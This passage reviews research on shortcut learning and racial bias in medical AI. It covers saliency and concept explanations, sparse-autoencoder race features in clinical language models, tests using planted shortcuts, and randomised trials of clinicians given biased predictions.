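The networks encoded sex most strongly, but the classifiers hardly used it. The best predictor of how much the classifiers used an attribute was how closely it correlated with the finding in the patients' records, which accounted for about half of the variation in use. Heart failure often produces visible fluid in the lungs, so it helps predict several findings.

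Removing race also barely changed the average difference in AUC between the best and worst racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the best group will always score somewhat higher than the worst in a finite sample. In Lotfinia and colleagues' Boston data, the median difference was 0.060, and they calculated that chance alone would produce a difference of 0.046.

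This study and Yang and colleagues' tested different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks for diagnosis, so the networks could learn a demographic shortcut, and compared error rates at a threshold. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen networks and compared AUCs. Their subtraction removed only the linear part of the information about race. A small neural network could still recover race from the edited features with an AUC of 0.91, so a hospital that retrained the whole network might get one that uses race.

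### OSCAR: locating shortcuts that people cannot see

A highlighted lower chest on a saliency map is ambiguous, like the highlighted diaphragms in the COVID-19 study. The network might be responding to fluid in the lungs or to something that reveals the patient's sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called OSCAR that tries to distinguish these possibilities. It compares the network under audit with two others, one trained to make the same diagnosis using data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, and one trained to predict sex.

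OSCAR makes saliency maps for all three networks on every test image and divides each map into regions. It ranks the regions of each map by importance and takes each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one overall ranking per network. The audited network and the sex network may rank regions similarly just because both look at the chest and ignore the background. OSCAR therefore fits a straight line that predicts each of their rankings from the balanced network's ranking, and keeps only what is left over. The main score is a partial correlation:

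ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex)

where each e is the list of leftovers, one per region. For example, the fit might predict that a region would be 40th in importance for the audited network and 35th for the sex network, when it is actually 10th and 8th. Both networks treat the region as much more important than the balanced network would suggest, which raises ρ. A map of each region's contribution to ρ shows where the suspected shortcut lies.

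Achara and colleagues tested this by creating the shortcut themselves, selecting 10,000 CheXpert training images so that sex predicted pleural effusion in all but 50. The partial correlation was 0.90–0.92 for one type of network and 0.76–0.80 for another, depending on how they divided the images. It was 0.89 for brain scans in which sex predicted Alzheimer's disease. As they added more patients who contradicted the association, the score for the chest X-rays fell towards zero, and accuracy for the worst-off group improved. Weakening the influence of the suspicious regions at test time also reduced the disparity.

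The same experiment provides good evidence that encoding an attribute is different from using it. A probe could read sex from one of the X-ray networks almost equally well whether the network relied heavily on sex or had little reason to. The probe's AUC was 0.924 when the training data contained the shortcut and 0.909 when the data were balanced.

OSCAR does not require anyone to recognise the shortcut in the image, but somebody must still name the attribute, record it for each patient and find enough cases to train a balanced network. It also identifies only locations, and a single location, such as the lower chest, may contain both fluid and the shadow of breast tissue. Its p-values come from shuffling the regions as though they were independent, but the default saliency method starts from a coarse grid (seven by seven cells for one of the networks), so neighbouring regions have similar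 values. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are. A map of regions may also show little when a signal is spread widely across the image, as the signal for race appears to be.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model that reads clinical notes has no image regions, so researchers look for race in its internal activity. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, h. In gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers, and these are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as the strengths of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In its basic form it has two steps:

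z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The first step, the encoder, calculates the feature strengths z, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's own direction and adds up the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that encourages sparsity. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Training normally fixes the length of each direction so that the network can't avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths. Other versions penalise or cap the number of active features.

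Suppose that h is (2, 2), and that the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder could use the first two at strength 2 each, for a total of 4, or the diagonal alone at a strength of about 2.83. Both reconstruct h almost exactly, but the penalty is lower for the diagonal. Researchers hope that directions learned in this way will correspond to something a person would recognise.

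Training doesn't name the features, so researchers usually collect passages in which a feature is most active and ask another language model to describe what they have in common. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that existing descriptions could be badly wrong for medical text. One feature was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. They wrote new descriptions by showing a model ten clinical passages that strongly activated each feature and ten that did not activate it. To check a description, they had a model use it to predict which new passages would activate the feature.

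A feature's description covers only what activates it. To find out what the feature does, researchers change its strength, put the reconstructed list back into the model and let the model continue. Setting the strength to zero tests whether a particular output depends on the feature. Increasing the strength tests whether the feature can push the output in some direction. This is weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily uses the feature, because the increase may go far beyond natural levels.

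### Race features in clinical language models

Ahsan and Wallace studied gemma-2-2B and the larger gemma-2-9B, using discharge summaries of patients who identified as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. The researchers trained a probe to predict race from the autoencoder's features, and in both models the most predictive feature was one for references to African Americans. That feature alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

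As expected, the feature responded to "Black" and "African-American", and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. These associations would be hard to discover from the model's answers alone, since someone would have to think to ask about each one.

To test the feature's effect, they gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They then increased the feature according to

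z′ = z + α·z_max

where z is the feature's strength, z_max is the strength of the most active feature and α sets the size of the increase. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients changed it by −1 and +9 points. The models also gave reasons for their answers, such as stress or a psychiatric medication, and none of these explanations mentioned race.

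The effect is striking but hard to interpret, for two reasons. Ahsan and Wallace chose α partly to produce many "yes" answers, so the figures are closer to a maximum than to a typical effect. More importantly, they describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race, but the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so increasing it might have introduced the idea of violence directly. The models usually started describing the patient as Black, so the feature certainly affects race, but the test can't separate the effect of race from the direct effect of introducing violence.

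Suppressing the feature worked fairly well on a simple task, in which the researchers asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Prompt asking the model to avoid stereotypes | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
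| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The paper treats a lower share as better. This is reasonable for shares close to 100%, but some of these conditions are more common among Black patients, so the right share is above zero but not obvious.

The method mostly failed on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace took between 223 and 437 real summaries for each of the three conditions and asked the models whether the patient was at risk. They also used 100 scenarios in which the patient should receive pain medication. Each case appeared in two versions that differed only in whether the patient was Black or white. This counterfactual test showed that race affected the outputs. For fibroids, calling the patient Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 0.51, enough to raise a 50% probability to 62%. The effects for cocaine abuse and high blood pressure were 0.15 and 0.18. For pain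 medication, the larger model favoured white patients and the smaller one favoured Black patients.

This time the researchers set every feature related to race to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The racial difference fell by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure, and did not change in the other three tests. Doing this in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the model to make no assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, although for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients.

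Editing the patient records, which needs no access to the model's internals, therefore established that race mattered in the realistic tasks. The autoencoder had suggested which associations to investigate, but the features it identified accounted for little of the effect. Both models are small and date from 2024, so larger models might behave differently, and all the notes came from one hospital. Ahsan and Wallace found similar associations in a feature of gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model from OpenAI, but that doesn't show whether suppressing the feature would work any better.

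They suspect that race is fairly concentrated in simple tasks but mixed with clinical concepts when a model reads a real patient's history. Suppressing those concepts as well could make the diagnosis worse. Kim and colleagues encountered this problem with X-rays. When they removed heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, two conditions whose frequency differs by race, the classifiers became less accurate and the difference between racial groups widened from 0.071 to 0.079.

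## An experiment that planted shortcuts and tested whether explanations reveal them

OSCAR and the race probes need someone to name an attribute before the audit begins. Post hoc explanations would be most valuable when nobody can, because an engineer who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut doesn't know what to edit to test for it. The team that examined the COVID-19 detectors swapped the side markers because it already suspected them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when the shortcut is not suspected in advance. They deliberately trained networks to rely on shortcuts, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal.

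### Planting a shortcut and checking that the network uses it

The researchers used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they altered the training images of one class. For hand X-rays, they altered the pre-puberty class by adding a hospital tag reading "MGH", adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background.

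A network might ignore a planted signal, so they measured how much each network relied on it. For a signal linked to class j, the spurious score is

score = P(output is j with the signal added | output was not j without it)

Suppose a network classifies 40 of 200 untagged hand X-rays as pre-puberty. The researchers set those 40 aside and paste the tag onto the other 160. If the network now classifies 144 of these as pre-puberty, the score is 144/160, or 0.90. If it classifies only 8 as pre-puberty, the score is 0.05. The researchers called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any of the planted signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

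A network that scored 0.5 would fall into neither group, so the experiment compares only very strong reliance on the shortcut with almost none. Reliance on shortcuts in real hospitals may often fall in between. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which uses the same kind of design to study training methods, tests the association at strengths of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95.

### Three kinds of explanation

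Adebayo and colleagues tested four feature attribution methods, which produce saliency maps. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients works like the Expected Gradients method used on the COVID-19 networks, but usually uses a single all-black baseline. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient backwards through the network and replaces negative values with zero at each ReLU.

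Concept activation measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The version in this study, called TCAV, needs a set of images that contain the concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and a set that do not. A linear probe separates the two sets using the network's internal activity h, and its weights give a direction v that stands for the concept. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is

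S = ∇ₕFₖ · v

where Fₖ is the network's output for class k. As an invented example with two neurons, let v be (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for an image is (1, 2), the sensitivity is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so moving the activity towards "tag" raises the output for the class. If the gradient is (2, −1.5), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and a small move in that direction has no effect. TCAV reports the share of a class's images with positive sensitivity. For bone age, the researchers tested the tag, stripes and blur along with the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the finger joints and the wrist.

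The third method ranks the training examples by their influence on the network's error for a test image. The influence of training example xᵢ on test image xₜ is

I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

Each ∇ℓ is the direction in which moving the parameters increases the error on that example, and H describes how the error surface curves. If training on two examples moves the parameters the same way, giving more weight to one lowers the error on the other. This calculation is unreliable for deep networks, so the researchers applied it to a linear model trained to imitate the network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the rankings describe the network only approximately.

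### What the saliency maps revealed

The researchers compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures and a variant of the third.

| Measure | Maps under test | Compared with | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Spurious network, images with the signal | A map marking only the signal | The method finds a shortcut the user already suspects |
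| Cause for concern | Spurious network, images without the signal | Normal network, same images | The user would see nothing unusual |
| False alarm | Normal network, images with the signal | Spurious network, same images | The user might reject a sound network |
| False alarm against truth | Normal network, images with the signal | A map marking only the signal | The map blames a signal the network ignores |

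These are the results for bone age.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against truth | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
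| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag when it was in the image, whether or not the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient marked it more clearly for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Someone who saw a bright tag on such a map could not tell whether the network relied on it.

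The saliency maps failed to reveal the blur even when the researchers knew about it. These maps mark places in an image, so they have no obvious way to represent a property of a place, such as blur.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no sign of the tag when it was absent from the image. Yet by their own scale, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two networks' maps were only weakly alike. Maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, but that comparison is missing. In any case, an engineer inspecting a single network would have no normal one to compare it with.

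### Sanity checks

Guided backpropagation was best at finding the known tag, but it produced similar maps for spurious and normal networks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already found a similar problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

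Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed as the weights became random. For networks trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit. The researchers compared its maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training, and the two looked very similar. This may explain the good score for the known tag, since printed letters have sharp edges, which a method that marks edges would highlight in any network.

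On integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores became unrelated to the original almost immediately. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape on the map.

Later papers dispute how much failing these tests proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the correct object and passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail because of the choice of task, or because the test ignored whether scores were positive or negative. Both papers accept that an explanation should depend on the network. Passing doesn't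 prove much either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both tests and still be useless for its intended task. Plain gradients passed in 2018, but in 2022 they marked tags that the network ignored.

### Concepts, training examples and signals that are out of sight

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them explicitly. It also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between spurious and normal networks. A network could rely almost entirely on the tag and still have normal-looking scores for the wrist and finger joints.

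The ranking of training examples responded to all three signals, including the blur. When the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images were tagged for a spurious network than for a normal one. But the user had to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. A standard quality check, which measures the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, could mislead the user. This share rose when the network relied on the shortcut, because all the tagged training images came from one class.

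All three methods therefore depend on what the user chooses to examine. A saliency map explains one output for one image, so it can't highlight a tag that isn't there. On an untagged X-ray, the network has to use other features, and the map may highlight the bones, which seems reasonable. The user also has to request the map for the class that the tag predicts. TCAV tests only the concepts that someone supplies, and an untagged test image gives the user no reason to look for tags among the training images.

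Inspecting more images helps only slowly if the signal is rare. Suppose 2% of a hospital's X-rays have the tag and an engineer inspects 20 at random. The chance that none has the tag is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The engineer would need to inspect about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognise that the highlighted tag was a fault and not one of the false alarms described above.

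Researchers have tried to remove the need to choose a concept or an image. Adebayo and colleagues examined a method that cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a more successful approach, an interpretable network that produces one explanatory picture for a whole class. When its developers planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, the words were clearly legible in the picture for that class. The picture doesn't depend on which patient's X-ray someone opens, but producing it requires designing the network for it from the start. The planted signal was again visible text.

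### The test with 200 people

Similarity scores don't measure what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers by how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples, or, as a control, only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

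| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who received no warning did not reject the spurious network, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2. The researchers conclude that none of the methods worked for people who did not know what to look for.

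The medians are slightly more favourable than that. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious network one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations apparently made people less confident in the spurious network. A middling rating would probably not stop a hospital from using a network, though it might prompt someone to investigate. Recognising dog breeds requires no medical knowledge, so the study can't settle how clinicians would respond. A later trial tested that directly.

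### Replacing the person with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) suspected that the explanations contained more information than people could see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, they therefore trained a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious network. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from new networks, and guessing would give 50%.

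The planted signals were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and faint random noise over the whole image. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on the other 30 of each.

| Image set | Signal | Saliency maps | Influential examples | Concepts |
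|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The classifier often succeeded on images without the signal, even when they belonged to classes unconnected with it. For saliency maps of such images, its accuracy was 98–100% on 3dshapes and 59–69% on dSprites. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in the 3dshapes maps that would have alerted a person. A shortcut apparently changes how a network processes images in general, and the maps reflect that change.

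They also criticise the earlier similarity measures. An artificial method they created, which outputs pure noise, scored 0.965 for detecting a known shortcut, against 1.000 for an ideal method. The classifier's accuracy separated the two clearly, at 51% for the noise and 82% for the ideal method. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so the scores seem to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the maps. This makes the scores of 0.35 and 0.65 in Adebayo and colleagues' table less reliable, but not the results of the user study.

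The reply's title calls the shortcuts unknown, but they are unknown only to the person reading the explanations. The classifier learned from 70 networks with exactly the signal it later had to detect. A hospital that could build those networks would already know about the shortcut, and could just add the signal to some images and calculate the spurious score. A stricter test would train the classifier on networks that use a square and try it on networks that use a stripe. The reply does show that the information exists, so the failure in 2022 was partly a failure to extract it.

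### Sorting thousands of maps into groups

Comparing maps across a whole dataset can reveal more. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) makes a map for every image and groups similar maps into clusters. If a network recognises most horses by their shape but some by a copyright notice, the maps for the second group should form their own cluster, which a person can look through to find out why.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether explanations reveal known shortcuts, most of which they had strengthened themselves. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and in the harder versions ten images in each class contradicted the shortcut. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. When the shortcut was a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling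 faces, SpRAy labelled 30 unsmiling faces as having the bold version, but only six of them did. In a test of hair colour where the shortcut was the person's gender, the researchers got no usable clusters.

Even the successes depended on prior knowledge. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut could repeat this. Some of their failures, however, look like discoveries. In a set of tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures that had a black bar across them. Nobody had planted the bar, and it appeared in only one class. The researchers did not test whether the network used it, but an audit should find unexpected possible shortcuts like this.

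They then compared five ways of correcting the networks. The table shows results for two of these methods, with accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. RR-ClArC finds the shortcut's direction in the network's activity, much as TCAV does, and penalises sensitivity to it, so it needs labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters images in ways that change the network's output. A teacher then judges whether each image's true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label.

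| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD was the best method in six of the nine task versions, though it did not improve results on the cancer task shown here. It is the only one of the five methods that needs no labels for the shortcut. The teacher has to recognise a smile but doesn't have to suspect that the watermark is a shortcut. In this study, however, the teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, which a hospital would not have. A human expert would have to judge thousands of generated images instead.

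Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) extend OSCAR in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. OSCAR's single ranking of regions can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. The new method makes a shortcut map for each image and sorts the maps into groups, usually eight. Auditors can then focus on the groups with many errors. When the researchers used half of the test images to estimate each group's risk, the riskiest 20% of the other half contained well over 20% of that half's errors.

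They also used the maps to change the networks' behaviour without retraining. In one test on chest X-rays, sex had predicted fluid around the lungs in 90% of the training images. A vision transformer's accuracy differed by 36.9 percentage points between the best and worst combinations of sex and diagnosis. Weakening the internal features in the suspected shortcut regions and strengthening those in the diagnostic regions reduced the gap by 12.8 points and raised accuracy by 3.2. Randomly shuffled shortcut maps did not reduce the gap, so the improvement depended on which regions were weakened. Covering the suspected regions in the image was less reliable. It widened the gap by 9.7 points for one network that classified tissue, perhaps because a hospital's staining affects the whole image.

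The "discovery" in the title refers to finding where a shortcut appears and which images it affects. As with OSCAR, the researchers had to choose and label the attribute in advance. They suggest that auditors first use other tools to find suspicious groups of errors, then test candidate attributes one at a time.

### Searching without a named shortcut

Several projects from 2026 try to generate those candidates automatically. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of many recordings. The networks learned four of the five planted associations as shortcuts. The method clearly described three of these, but it reported the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for networks without a shortcut, a better record than the saliency maps had in 2022, though based on few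 cases.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces connections between concepts inside a vision transformer and flags concepts that the model uses to recognize a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased images. The method needs no human annotation, and the examples include shortcuts for freight cars and hummingbirds. Sparse autoencoders have been less dependable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that they show promise when the shortcut is simple but often fail on data unlike the training data.

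*UNMASK* (2026) starts from the data instead of the network. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It writes each pattern as a yes-or-no rule that a program can apply to every text. A second model later edits texts to create counterfactuals. The language model can suggest patterns the developers never considered, but only ones it can put into words and code. Radiologists might struggle to describe the traces of race or scanner type in an X-ray that way.

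## A trial that gave clinicians biased predictions with explanations

Clinicians as well as engineers might use a model's explanations to catch a bias. A hospital can show an explanation to the clinician treating the patient, who has the medical knowledge to notice when the model relies on something irrelevant. US regulators had encouraged this, and Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states.

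Each participant worked through nine vignettes (short case descriptions) in an online survey. Every vignette described a patient with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen, and included the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants made three assessments per vignette, judging whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each responsible, because a patient could have more than one of these.

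According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes came without AI and provided a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone.

### How the researchers built the biased models

Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes three biased models:

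- The first always predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.
- The second always predicted a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body-mass index of 30 or more.
- The third always predicted a high likelihood of COPD when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

Each participant saw only one of these models, which made standard predictions for the other two diseases. The first two models would mostly cause false alarms for old or heavy patients. The third model's cue resembles the traces of image processing that may have helped X-ray networks recognise a hospital.

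The explanations were heatmaps on the X-ray, a form of saliency map. In an example from University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The heatmap for a patient without pneumonia marked areas outside the lungs, including features such as bone density that indicate age. The heart-failure model's heatmaps highlighted body fat, as Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

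These explanations pointed to a real fault, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the fault to be obvious. They expected participants to notice it and stop relying on the predictions. This made the trial a fairly easy test for explanations, because a heatmap could show a real model's bias much less clearly.

### What happened to accuracy

Participants were right in 73% of their assessments at baseline. The table shows their accuracy with each model and the change from baseline in percentage points.

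| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

Most of the fall with biased predictions came from participants accepting the models' false alarms, which lowered their specificity (the share of absent conditions they correctly ruled out).

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points. Each group made roughly 2,000 assessments with a biased model, so chance alone could move the difference between the groups by about 3 points in either direction. The true margin is wider because assessments by the same person are not independent. The heatmaps may therefore have given no protection or a modest amount. The extra 1.5 points from adding heatmaps to the standard model are uncertain for the same reason.

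If these figures held in practice, a tool with heatmaps would make clinicians less accurate overall once its bias affected more than about a third of patients. Without heatmaps, the threshold would be about a fifth. Even below these thresholds, the affected patients would be worse off.

### Why the heatmaps gave no warning

Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. For the pneumonia model, a participant had to know that the colours marked the areas that influenced the prediction, notice that they covered bone instead of lung, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Someone might instead have assumed the heatmap was just imprecise. The prediction may also have seemed reasonable, since pneumonia is common in people over 80.

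The bias was also hard to spot because it was a pattern across patients, and a heatmap for one 84-year-old can't show that the model predicts pneumonia for everyone that old. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, from 2025, recommends looking for systematic bias in global explanations, which summarise what a model relies on over many cases. A developer or a hospital's audit team can do that more easily than a clinician with one patient.

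Clinicians may also pay explanations little attention. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), doctors examined simulated intensive-care patients and prescribed treatment for sepsis, with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. The doctors did not look at the explanations any more when the advice was unsafe, according to a review of the field by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

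The trial can't show whether clinicians would do better in other conditions. It was an online survey, so no patient was at risk, and real wards have different pressures and distractions. The participants were younger than average. They had only a few cases to get used to the model and saw only one type of explanation. Training might have helped, although a warning made little difference to most participants in the dog-breed study.

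The trial randomised which clinicians saw heatmaps, so the comparison between those who saw them and those who didn't is sound. But everyone did the baseline vignettes first, so the 11-point fall from baseline could partly reflect tiredness or harder cases.

### Relying on wrong advice

A follow-up by the same team makes that explanation less likely. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians and used 45 real cases of respiratory failure. Their main comparison covered the same diagnoses with and without AI, nearly all of which the model got wrong, and adjusted for differences between patients. Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%.

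The researchers also tested a remedy called selective prediction, in which the system withholds doubtful predictions and tells the clinician to decide alone. Developers usually evaluate this by assuming that clinicians will then decide as they would without AI. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
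|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Treated for a condition the patient did not have | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Not treated for a condition the patient had | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

The intervals are wide, probably because the cases varied widely in difficulty, but the comparisons between experimental conditions are more precise. Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more diagnoses than they did without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. In respiratory failure, failing to give a needed treatment can be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

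In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 among those who had. Experience with such tools might therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

The test favored selective prediction because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A hospital would need some other signal, such as disagreement among the models in a deep ensemble, which would miss a bias that all the models share.

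Excessive reliance on a computer's advice, which researchers call automation bias, can be much stronger than in the Michigan studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

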